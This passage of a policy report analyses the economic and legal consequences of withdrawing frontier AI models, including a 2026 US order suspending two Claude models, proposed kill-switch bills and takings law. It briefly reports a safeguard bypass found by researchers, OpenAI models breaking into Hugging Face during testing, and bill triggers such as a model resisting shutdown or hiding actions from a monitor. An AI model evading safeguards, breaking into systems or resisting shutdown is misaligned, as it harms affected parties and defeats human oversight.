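where Vₜ is the value of the work people would have done with the model in month t, Sₜ is the value of what they can do with the next best substitute, and the sum runs over the months they need to adapt. For the first few weeks, a company might get less done than it did before it ever used AI, because the people who knew the old way of working have left. If the substitute never catches up, the sum has no natural end and part of the loss is permanent.

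By this measure, someone can use a model heavily without depending on it much. People now make about a fifth as many search-like queries in ChatGPT as on Google, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), and most of these users could go back to Google within a minute. A company whose refund system calls Claude through an API might send very few requests, but its refunds would stop until someone rewrote the software.

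### How many people and businesses use AI

ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by early December 2026, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews (2026), a Chinese news site that cites Bloomberg. In February it had 900 million.

Businesses have been slower to adopt AI. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of them whether they have used AI in any business function. Between November 2025 and early October 2026, the share answering yes rose from 17.3% to 24.6%. In health care and social assistance it rose from 18.1% to 27.6%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026) calculates in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that an average of 40.7% of companies with at least 250 employees answered yes over the six surveys to October 4. The question also covers machine learning and voice recognition, so some businesses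 that answered yes may not use a frontier model. Because of an executive order, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI since October 19, so later answers may not be comparable.

British figures are a little higher. The ONS, the UK's statistics office, found that about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, up from 12% in 2023. But The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* notes that the average user had only 1.6 kinds of AI tool.

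Other sources give much higher numbers. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of the businesses in data from Ramp, a corporate card company, paid for an AI product in September 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and 69% of the executives' firms used AI. Much of the difference probably comes from which businesses each source covers. The Census Bureau surveys every kind of employer, including many small shops and restaurants, while Ramp's customers are more likely to be technology companies.

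Employees may also use AI without their employer counting it, so a manager might not find out how much staff relied on ChatGPT until access ended. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of US firms used AI in late 2025, while about 41% of individuals in a separate survey used generative AI for work.

### How much they depend on it

Most of this use looks fairly shallow. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

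*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) describes how American businesses use AI, based on a longer Census questionnaire from the winter of 2025–26. Among businesses that used AI, 57% did so in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing. Their workers mainly used generative AI to write or edit (85%), search for information or technical help (50%) and analyse documents (47%). Two thirds of the businesses used AI only to help people with tasks, not to replace people or create new tasks. Those people could continue their work without it, though more slowly.

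The workers who did their jobs without AI are mostly still employed. In a Census Bureau survey cited in *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026), 95.7% of businesses reported that AI had not changed their employment in the previous six months, and the rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases. This is a good reason to expect that ending access would cause a modest loss in most of the economy, although the survey dates from last winter and the models have improved a lot since.

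Companies use the API to build processes that run without anyone watching. In September 2025 Anthropic classified 77% of business use of its API as automation, compared with about half of use on its Claude.ai website. Coding was about 44% of API traffic, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*.

Anthropic (2026) sampled its traffic again in February for the March edition of its Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude. The share of API traffic that went to computer and mathematical tasks, which are mostly coding, had grown by 14% since August, so coding was perhaps half of all API traffic. The ten most common tasks made up 33% of the traffic. Two uses had at least doubled their share in three months: sales outreach, such as researching leads and drafting emails to them, and automated trading, such as monitoring markets and proposing investments. The share of automation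 in the API had fallen sharply, so the 77% figure is probably too high now.

A company that loses an automated sales tool loses some sales. If a trading system stops while it holds open positions, the losses could be larger and come much faster, and other people would share them. Traffic figures don't distinguish between these cases, so they are a poor basis for deciding who should lose access last.

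Software companies probably depend on frontier models the most, and Anthropic is an extreme example. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. The company produced more code per person, closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so they could not take over the work if the agents disappeared, and much of it would not get done. An agent hour is worth less than a human hour, though, so the ratio doesn't mean Anthropic would lose six sevenths of its output.

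Programmers also rely more on the strongest models. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) reported that Opus, its top model class in that data, handled 54% of sessions in Claude Code, its programming tool, but only 10% of ordinary conversations and office tasks. Price and usage limits explain part of the difference, but it suggests that a weaker permitted model would be a tolerable substitute for many people who chat with Claude and a poor one for programmers.

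The Census figure of 27.6% for health care is the share of businesses that use AI. It covers everything from hospitals to nurseries, and includes clinics that use AI only to draft letters. Software that reads X-rays is usually a specialised model, which a withdrawal of general-purpose models would not affect. The loss would be more serious for hospitals where doctors rely on a frontier model to write up notes or check a diagnosis, but the Census figure doesn't show how many of these there are.

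Public services are hard to judge for a similar reason. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to US federal agencies for $1, so a contract is weak evidence that an agency needs the product. Defence provides better evidence. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but he gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. The government apparently thought that its armed forces could not switch immediately, even though other companies' models were available.

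### Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. The block came with little warning, so economists could compare Italians with people elsewhere who kept their access.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They subtracted the change in other countries' output from the change in Italy's to remove effects common to all of Europe. Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after Italy blocked ChatGPT, then recovered.

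Output recovered partly because users got round the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky also compared Italy with a weighted mix of other countries and found a significant rise in the use of bypass tools such as Tor, which hides a user's location. Some of the output may have been lost because people spent time setting these tools up.

Later estimates are much smaller. *Beyond Code* (2025) found that Italian programmers' productivity immediately fell by 8.7%, and notes that evasion of the ban would make the true effect larger than the measured one. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a second paper by Kreitmeir and Raschky, found that less experienced programmers at first produced more and better code without ChatGPT, but that the ban slowed work on resolving reported bugs and requests. Perhaps beginners had been wasting time on bad suggestions. The 2023 models made many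 more mistakes than today's.

Investors seem to have reacted too. The accounting researcher Jeremy Bertomeu and three colleagues found that, during the ban, share returns were about 9% lower for Italian companies whose work was more exposed to generative AI than for less exposed ones. That difference seems far too large to be explained by the temporary loss of a four-month-old chatbot. Investors may have feared that stricter regulation would follow, or something else may have hurt the more exposed companies that month.

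A range from a 50% fall to a temporary improvement for some people is a weak basis for a forecast. GitHub records how much code people submit, not what it is worth, and *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that researchers who study natural experiments often lack detailed data on individual tasks. The ban also happened when few people used ChatGPT for much of their work, everybody could remember working without it the previous November, and programmers could still use other AI tools, such as GitHub Copilot. Losing every frontier model in 2026 would be worse on all three counts. Evasion would also be harder, because a VPN can make an Italian user appear to be in France but cannot restore access to a model that the developer has stopped serving everywhere.

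### Four days without a chatbot

A small, more recent study from South Korea, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), asked ten frequent users to avoid language models for four working days and to write a diary entry whenever they wanted to use one. The participants included six students, a junior developer and a private English teacher.

Without the chatbot, people worked more slowly and often underestimated how long a task would take. One teacher adjusted her schedule or worked overtime. Others accepted lower standards, including one who stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. Some asked colleagues for help, which they had been avoiding, and two found the colleagues more useful than the chatbot. Several people said they understood their work better when they did it themselves.

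Many participants put off work until the study ended. One described "putting things off," and another would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week. Postponed work still has to be done eventually, so the four-day study probably understates the losses from a permanent withdrawal. It could also overstate them, because four days isn't long enough to learn another way of working. The study had ten volunteers, most of them in their twenties and chosen because they relied on chatbots, so it is better evidence of what kinds of problems arise than of how large they would be.

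Outages have the same limitation. A failure at the internet company Cloudflare took ChatGPT offline for several hours in November 2025. The total damage that day doesn't measure what losing ChatGPT alone would cost, because the failure also disrupted many other services and users knew ChatGPT would come back.

### Why routine retirements are a poor guide

Developers retire models all the time, with little effect on the economy. Anthropic promises business customers at least 60 days' notice. OpenAI gave API users three months before it shut down a preview of GPT-4.5 in July 2025. During the notice period, a customer has to switch its software to another model, rerun its tests and rewrite any instructions that don't work the same way with the new model. This can take an afternoon for a simple tool, but much longer for a bank or a hospital that must check and document every change.

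Private users can be harder to satisfy. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. So many people complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Some of them had come to think of GPT-4o as a friend, and GPT-5's better test scores did not make up for losing it. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, with two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given the size of ChatGPT's user base, that could still be hundreds of thousands of people, and some of them protested again.

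The GPT-4o episode shows that people can lose something that productivity measures leave out. It is weak evidence about the losses from a withdrawal, because everyone who lost GPT-4o could use a more capable model the same day. In the formula above, S was higher than V for most customers, so their only real loss was the effort of switching. If all frontier models were withdrawn, S would be lower than V.

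Customers would also all switch at once. When a federal order took two leading models offline in June 2026, their users could turn to other companies' models. If every leading model closed on the same day, the suppliers of permitted models might not have enough chips or support staff to serve the sudden rush of customers.

The loss would depend heavily on what happened to open-weight models. The best ones are only some months behind the leading models, so withdrawing only Claude, GPT and Gemini would set most users back by less than a year of progress. If the law also stopped companies from hosting strong open models, users would be left with whatever the ban still allowed and would lose considerably more.

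### A rough estimate of the loss

No one has measured V or S for the whole economy, but an example shows which numbers matter. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, who expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over three years. Suppose the United States withdrew all frontier models at the end of 2026, about a year into that period.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
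| US output per year | $30 trillion | Rounded GDP |
| Productivity gain from AI over three years | 1.4% | Executives' forecast in Yotzov and colleagues |
| Part of the gain achieved so far | One third | Assumption: the gain arrives evenly |
| AI's current contribution (V) | $140 billion a year | Calculated |
| Part that substitutes keep (S) | One half | Assumption |
| Initial gap (V − S) | $70 billion a year | Calculated |
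| Time to close the gap | Two years, at a steady rate | Assumption |
| Total loss | $70 billion | Calculated: the average gap is $35 billion a year for two years |

That is about 0.2% of one year's output, or roughly $200 for each American. The loss would be $28 billion if substitutes kept 80% of the value, and $140 billion if they kept none.

The estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. Most of the same executives had seen no effect on productivity so far, so one third may be too high. The forecast also covers all AI, including specialised software that would keep running. But the executives answered before this year's best models came out, and they could hardly have anticipated companies that work the way Anthropic now does. The example also leaves out further gains that better use of the models would have brought.

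It also leaves out personal use, which made up around 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays and nearly half at weekends in Anthropic's June report. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, so GDP includes very little of its value to them. If each of the 1.2 billion weekly users valued ChatGPT at $5 a month more than its best substitute, which is purely a guess, together they would lose $72 billion a year. The figure is worldwide, but it suggests that private users could lose about as much as businesses.

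### Overnight or with notice

The figures in the table are based on work carrying on at a slightly lower level from the first day. An overnight cut-off would also cause a period of disruption, in which software fails, queues grow and companies discover that a supplier had been using Claude. A 1% fall in US output lasting two weeks would cost about $12 billion. Nobody knows whether the fall would be that large, but the damage would probably be very uneven, with most businesses inconvenienced and a few unable to operate.

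Advance notice would avoid most of this, since customers could test replacements first, and it would also reduce the longer-term loss. If the two years of adaptation in the example began with an announcement, and access ended a year later, half of the gap would already have closed. The remaining loss would be about $18 billion instead of $70 billion, although companies would also have spent money preparing. This assumes that companies start on time, but some would wait, hoping for an extension, as businesses often do with such deadlines.

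However long a phase-out lasts, it doesn't improve the substitute. A programmer who needs the strongest model for a difficult job will still lose access to it at the end. A phase-out therefore helps most when users need time to rebuild a process, and least when no permitted model can do the work.

### How a freeze raises the cost of a later withdrawal

The economy would probably lose more if a government froze models now and withdrew them later than if it withdrew them now. If the executives' forecast is correct and AI's contribution reaches the full 1.4% by about the start of 2029, the same calculation gives a loss of $210 billion, three times the figure for late 2026.

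Businesses have adopted AI faster than they expected. In April 2026, businesses in the Census survey expected AI use among them to reach about 22% by the autumn, according to Bonney and colleagues, and by early October it was 24.6%. A freeze would not stop adoption from growing, because companies can keep finding new uses for a model that no longer improves.

People also seem to get better at using the models with practice. In Anthropic's February data, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 4 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users, after controlling for differences in task, model and country. Some of this gap may exist because people who got poor results stopped using the models, but if practice helps, V will rise during a freeze.

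The evidence on whether people lose skills when they use AI is mixed. All ten participants in the Korean study said language models had got in the way of learning or developing skills. In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, 68% said they learned more with AI and 57% said it had made their skills more valuable. Both findings are self-reported, and Anthropic accepts that skills can erode even while people report learning.

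Hiring may matter more in the long run. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior positions had become a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring as its agents took on more work. If other companies do the same for five years, they will have fewer experienced people who could work without the models, and withdrawing the models over a year or two would not leave enough time to train more.

Substitutes could improve too, which would offset some of this loss. Better scaffolding would improve the smaller models that were still permitted, as would more efficient training if the ban allowed research on it. A regulator could also limit the losses from a later withdrawal by requiring hospitals, banks and other essential services to maintain a tested fallback and practise using it, just as hospitals test their backup generators.

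## The June 2026 order and the legal power to withdraw a model

The closest a government has come to withdrawing a frontier model is the order that Anthropic received from the US Commerce Department on Friday, June 12, 2026. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and took effect immediately. That day, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone. It had released the models three days earlier, and customers lost them without notice.

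Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model underneath. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against hacking. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. Older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online.

### How a rule about foreigners became a worldwide shutdown

The order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to the two models, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order did not ask for a worldwide shutdown. Under the export rules, a foreign national is roughly anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, plus any company incorporated abroad. The licence requirement therefore covered a customer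 in Paris and some of Anthropic's engineers in California.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An email address and a payment card don't prove citizenship, and a company that uses Claude through the API may have foreign customers of its own. Anthropic therefore had to cut off everyone to comply that evening.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government was reacting to a report in which Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. CyberScoop also attributes the order to the administration's alarm at the report.

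Anthropic objected that the reported weakness was narrow and had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could find too. It doubted that any developer could make a model impossible to trick. It argued that if one narrow weakness justified recalling a model, no company could launch anything. It later reported that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report.

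Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. But if the results are right, the shutdown denied attackers very little, because they could have used another model. The government's best reply is probably that what the report found mattered less than what might come next. The same safeguards restricted access to Mythos-level hacking skills, and someone had found a gap in them within days of launch.

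Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order met none of those standards.

### Did Commerce have the authority?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One is a regulation covering items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

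The first ground fits the order badly, because a rule about military intelligence in a few countries is an odd basis for cutting off a Canadian law firm. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

Using a model also probably doesn't count as exporting it. The law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but a Claude user only gets answers to questions and never sees the weights or the source code. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill now in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors don't think the department already has it.

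Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers an argument Commerce would probably make, that access to a model could amount to handing over the technology because a foreign laboratory can ask it huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can slowly reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of slow copying should make access an export for a model but not for ordinary software.

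*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. It also raised the possibility that a single answer from a model could be controlled technology if it helped someone build a controlled item, but the letter restricted the models and didn't mention particular answers. Commerce would have a much stronger case if a company gave foreigners the weights, since the weights are the technology itself.

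Members of Congress from both parties also asked about the process. In a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four of them asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice steps in the 2018 Act, whether it had first given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and whether other models had the same ability. According to S&P Global (2026), the department's export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

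On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never decide whether the order was legal.

Even if it was, export law would be a poor tool for enforcing a ban on superintelligence. It restricts foreigners' access, and Americans lost Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't tell them from foreigners. With a few months' notice, a company could check passports and keep serving citizens. The order also left Anthropic's American staff free to use both models for research.

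### How access came back

Mythos 5 returned first. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic provide it without a licence to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Anthropic said these organisations run and defend critical infrastructure. Anthropic's own foreign employees also regained access to Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5.

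So the version with fewer safeguards returned before the one with more. The government apparently trusted a list of known users more than any filter. On the same day, another developer launched its newest models only to partners whose names it had shared with the government, at the government's request, and called the restriction temporary.

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, a smaller, separate AI system that screens requests, to stop the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests during ordinary programming more often than before, and Claude passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The restored product was therefore slightly less convenient, although the underlying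 model was presumably the same.

Anthropic also promised to give government officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It promised to tell officials quickly about serious weaknesses and to set aside computing power for joint research.

Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. "Approve" is a surprising word because, ten days before the order, the White House had chosen voluntary review of new models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing, as a critic pointed out in Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. For 19 days the United States still had a form of revocable permission, with no published tests, deadline for review or independent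 body to hear an appeal.

### What the shutdown cost

Customers who had switched to Fable 5 could go back to Opus 4.8 or use another company's model. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and the American defence contractor Palantir advised customers abroad to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate", according to Lawfare. Lawfare also reports that users worldwide have lost trust and that it will be hard to rebuild.

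CEPA, a Washington think tank, says the order hurt cybersecurity defenders, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. Allied governments had little time to do more than complain, because replacing an important supplier takes far longer than 19 days. Any effect on what they buy will appear in contracts over the next few years.

Nobody seems to have measured the order's financial cost well. The investment newsletter Weiss Ratings points out in *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* that two revenue readings about two and a half months apart cannot isolate the effect of a 19-day suspension. FutureSearch instead forecast the effect on Anthropic's value. Its pessimistic estimate was about $627 billion after 90 days with the order in place and about $720 billion once Commerce had lifted it, while its middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. If this one forecaster's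 guesses are right, the order made a bad outcome worse without changing the likely one much.

The disruption was probably small mainly because the models were new. Three days is long enough for a few enthusiasts to move their work to a new model, but not for a hospital to rebuild its records system around one or for people to forget how to work without it. Anthropic called Fable 5 a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that figure covers everyone who could use it, whether or not they had come to rely on it. Withdrawing a model and all its rivals after two years of use would be much more disruptive.

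The episode is better evidence of how a withdrawal works in practice. A government can remove a model from use worldwide within hours, without going to court or passing a new law, if the developer controls the weights and chooses to obey. An order aimed at some users can cut off all of them if the developer can't tell them apart, so a regulator that wants hospitals to keep access should make sure in advance that developers can identify them.

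The US military's break with Anthropic is better evidence about models in long use. In March, the government blacklisted the company after the dispute that led President Trump to tell agencies to stop using Claude. By mid-June, the Department of War said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). The department was in a public feud with Anthropic and had good reason to make the move look easy. But if the figure is roughly right, a large organisation can replace most of its use of one developer's models within about four months when other frontier models are available, though the last third takes longer.

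### Two bills that would create a clearer power

Three of the four members who wrote to Lutnick later sponsored bills that would replace this improvised procedure. Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act on July 23, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day.

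Under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a material risk that the model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model would have to help with a weapon, commit an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. The power covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, and extends to development and internal use.

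The process would work as follows:

1. Commerce gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. It issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days and must state what would get the order lifted.
3. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. Commerce must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
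4. Commerce can then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it as often as it likes, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.

A court could overturn a final order as arbitrary or unlawful, but until a final order existed, it could review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. A shutdown as short as the one in June could therefore end before any judge could review the evidence. Developers would get a fairer hearing than Anthropic did, but mostly from the department that issued the order.

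The bill also covers modified versions of a suspended model and new models trained largely on its outputs. This would stop a developer from making a close copy and selling it under another name. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

Another clause would make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It seems meant to prevent a repeat of the June order. But a future secretary could cite foreign espionage instead, and courts would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

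The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), by contrast, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security act only after a "covered incident", such as a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, escaping control, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage that nobody intended. A researchers' report of a weakness in a model's safeguards would not be enough.

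The bill also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that its sponsors introduced it days after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which OpenAI said happened during an internal evaluation. OpenAI could therefore argue that the bill did not cover the incident that had increased support for it. The government could answer that the exclusion no longer applies once a model is inside another company's systems, but the bill's wording leaves this open to dispute.

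The bill applies to companies that sell access to a model and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so a developer could avoid the bill by letting only its own staff use its strongest model. A company under an order would have to preserve the weights, which investigators would need. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, or challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days, but a request to reconsider would not suspend the order.

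By late July Congress had not agreed on a federal framework for AI. In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

Neither bill would serve as a ban, because both deal with emergencies and the FRONTIER Act would require the secretary to lift an order once the danger had passed. A legislature would need a separate law, such as the Sanders-Casar bill, to keep a model offline because it might help someone build superintelligence in five years.

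### Powers already in force in Europe and the United States

The European Union has a clearer power under Article 93 of the AI Act, which lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where this is "necessary and appropriate". In product law, withdrawal stops further supply, while recall applies to products customers already have. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission can hold a structured dialogue with the developer and make the developer's promises binding. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026.

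The AI Act also gives developers until August 2, 2027 to bring models they put on the EU market before August 2, 2025 into compliance. Under the Commission's guidelines, they need not retrain an old model where that is impossible. This temporary grandfathering covers few of today's leading models, because most were released later. Fable 5 would have had to comply from the day it was released.

The Commission can take a model off the European market but can't make a company switch it off in the United States. It also has little power over models that a company uses only for its own internal work, since most of the rules depend on supplying a model to others. The Act could enforce a worldwide ban only if other governments took similar action.

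The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further than withdrawal and made companies delete models. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had deceptively collected data from Facebook users, to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. In a 2021 settlement, the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete the face-recognition models it had trained on users' photos without proper consent. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted similar terms in 2022 over children's data, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid did so in 2023 over face recognition in its shops.

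These orders show that American regulators can treat a model as something a company must give up, but they are a weak precedent for a ban. Most were settlements, so the companies never tested the FTC's power in court. The models were small by frontier standards, and the FTC's theory was that a company should not profit from data it had obtained or used unlawfully. That theory doesn't cover a model whose developer broke no law in training it. Congress could give the FTC a new rule to enforce, but without one the agency could hardly ban a lawful model for being too capable.

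| Power | What triggers it | Does it reach internal use? | How long it lasts | Destruction of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter of June 2026 | Risk of foreign military-intelligence use | Foreign staff only | Until Commerce lifts it | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Yes | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | An incident outside testing | Yes, for models the company also sells | No fixed limit | No, the company must preserve them |
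| EU AI Act | Breach of the rules or serious systemic risk | Mostly not | No fixed limit | No |
| FTC deletion order | Unfair or deceptive conduct | Yes | Permanent | Yes |

### Would the United States owe compensation?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Model weights would probably count as property, since the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can. Whether a ban "takes" the weights is a harder question, and it depends a good deal on what the government does with them.

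*Mugler v. Kansas* (1887) is the government's best case. Peter Mugler built a brewery in Salina in 1877, when brewing was legal. Kansas then prohibited alcohol, and the brewery, which had been worth $10,000, was worth at most $2,500 for any other purpose. The Supreme Court held that the state owed him no compensation, because a legislature that forbids a harmful use of property has not taken the property.

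A freeze would restrict developers less than Kansas restricted Mugler, since they could keep selling the model and would lose only the chance to improve it. Withdrawal is closer to Mugler's position, because the company would keep an asset that it could no longer use for its main purpose. The Kansas law also let officers destroy liquor and equipment at premises where the law was being broken, which gives some support to destroying weights. That support is weaker if a developer switched off its model on the day the ban began, because it would not be breaking the law as the Kansas owners were.

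*Andrus v. Allard* (1979) is closer on the facts, because it concerned existing stock. Federal rules banned the sale of eagle feathers, even in artefacts that traders had acquired legally before the law protected the birds. The traders lost, although the rules had removed the most profitable use of their goods. The Court reasoned that they still had most of an owner's rights, because they could keep the artefacts, give them away or charge people to see them.

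By the same reasoning, a freeze is safe, and so probably is a withdrawal that lets the developer keep the weights in storage. The reasoning in *Andrus* gives the government little help if the developer must erase every copy, because the developer then keeps nothing. The government would have to rely on *Mugler* and similar cases, such as *Miller v. Schoene* (1928). In *Miller*, Virginia had ordered landowners to cut down diseased cedar trees that threatened nearby apple orchards. The Court did not require the state to pay for the loss of the living trees, although the owners could use the timber.

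Developers would rely on *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). A programme meant to support raisin prices required growers to give the government part of their crop, 47% in one year. The Court held that this was a taking, however good the reason, because the government had physically appropriated the raisins. It added that a limit on how many raisins growers could sell might hurt them just as much without being a taking, since the Constitution "is concerned with means as well as ends".

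*Horne* doesn't apply to a freeze, because the developer hands nothing over. It doesn't clearly cover destruction either, if the company erases its own copies and the government gets nothing. A federal appeals court used similar reasoning in *Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan* (2020), rejecting a claim by owners of banned gun attachments because Maryland had not required them to surrender the devices to the state or anyone else.

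The risk of a takings claim rises if officials take the weights away. A government might want to keep a withdrawn model for its own researchers or soldiers, which would closely resemble the taking of raisins in *Horne*. Even holding the weights in government storage to enforce a freeze could lead to a claim, though a developer that kept its own copy would have lost much less. Sealed storage on the company's premises would be safer. The government could make depositing the weights a condition of a licence, as it did with pesticide safety data in *Monsanto*. In *Horne*, however, the Court refused to extend that reasoning to raisins, which it called a healthy snack rather than a dangerous pesticide. The two sides would presumably disagree about whether a frontier model is more like the raisins or the pesticide.

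Courts usually decide cases between these extremes by weighing three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978): how much the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and what kind of action the government took. Developers have warned about the dangers of their own products for years, which makes it harder to argue that regulation surprised them. A temporary suspension is even easier to defend, because the Court held in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

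Customers would probably get no compensation. In *Omnia v. United States* (1923), a company lost a valuable contract to buy steel because the government had requisitioned the steelmaker's output, and the Court held that the government owed the company nothing. A business that had built its software around Claude would be in much the same position.

Congress could therefore impose a freeze with little risk of owing much compensation, and could probably order a withdrawal without owing any. Destroying the weights is more likely to lead to years of litigation, and taking them for government use would probably require payment. The amount could be huge for a company worth around a trillion dollars, although a court would value only the weights, not the whole company.

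Congress could also choose to pay developers when the Constitution doesn't require it, and other countries may have to pay, as Germany had to pay nuclear operators. Payment might be worthwhile if it persuaded developers to hand over every copy of a model, since inspectors have no good way to find copies that a company hides.

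## Whether revenue from permitted models would erode a ban

Congress could probably impose a freeze without owing developers much compensation, but developers would keep earning money from the models that remained available. Some supporters of withdrawal expect developers to spend part of that money on getting the ban repealed or loosened until it hardly matters. If they are right, withdrawing the models would prevent this by cutting off the income.

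Frozen models would probably make money, but it is much less clear that a shortage of money limits lobbying now, or that withdrawing the models would create one.

### The money at stake

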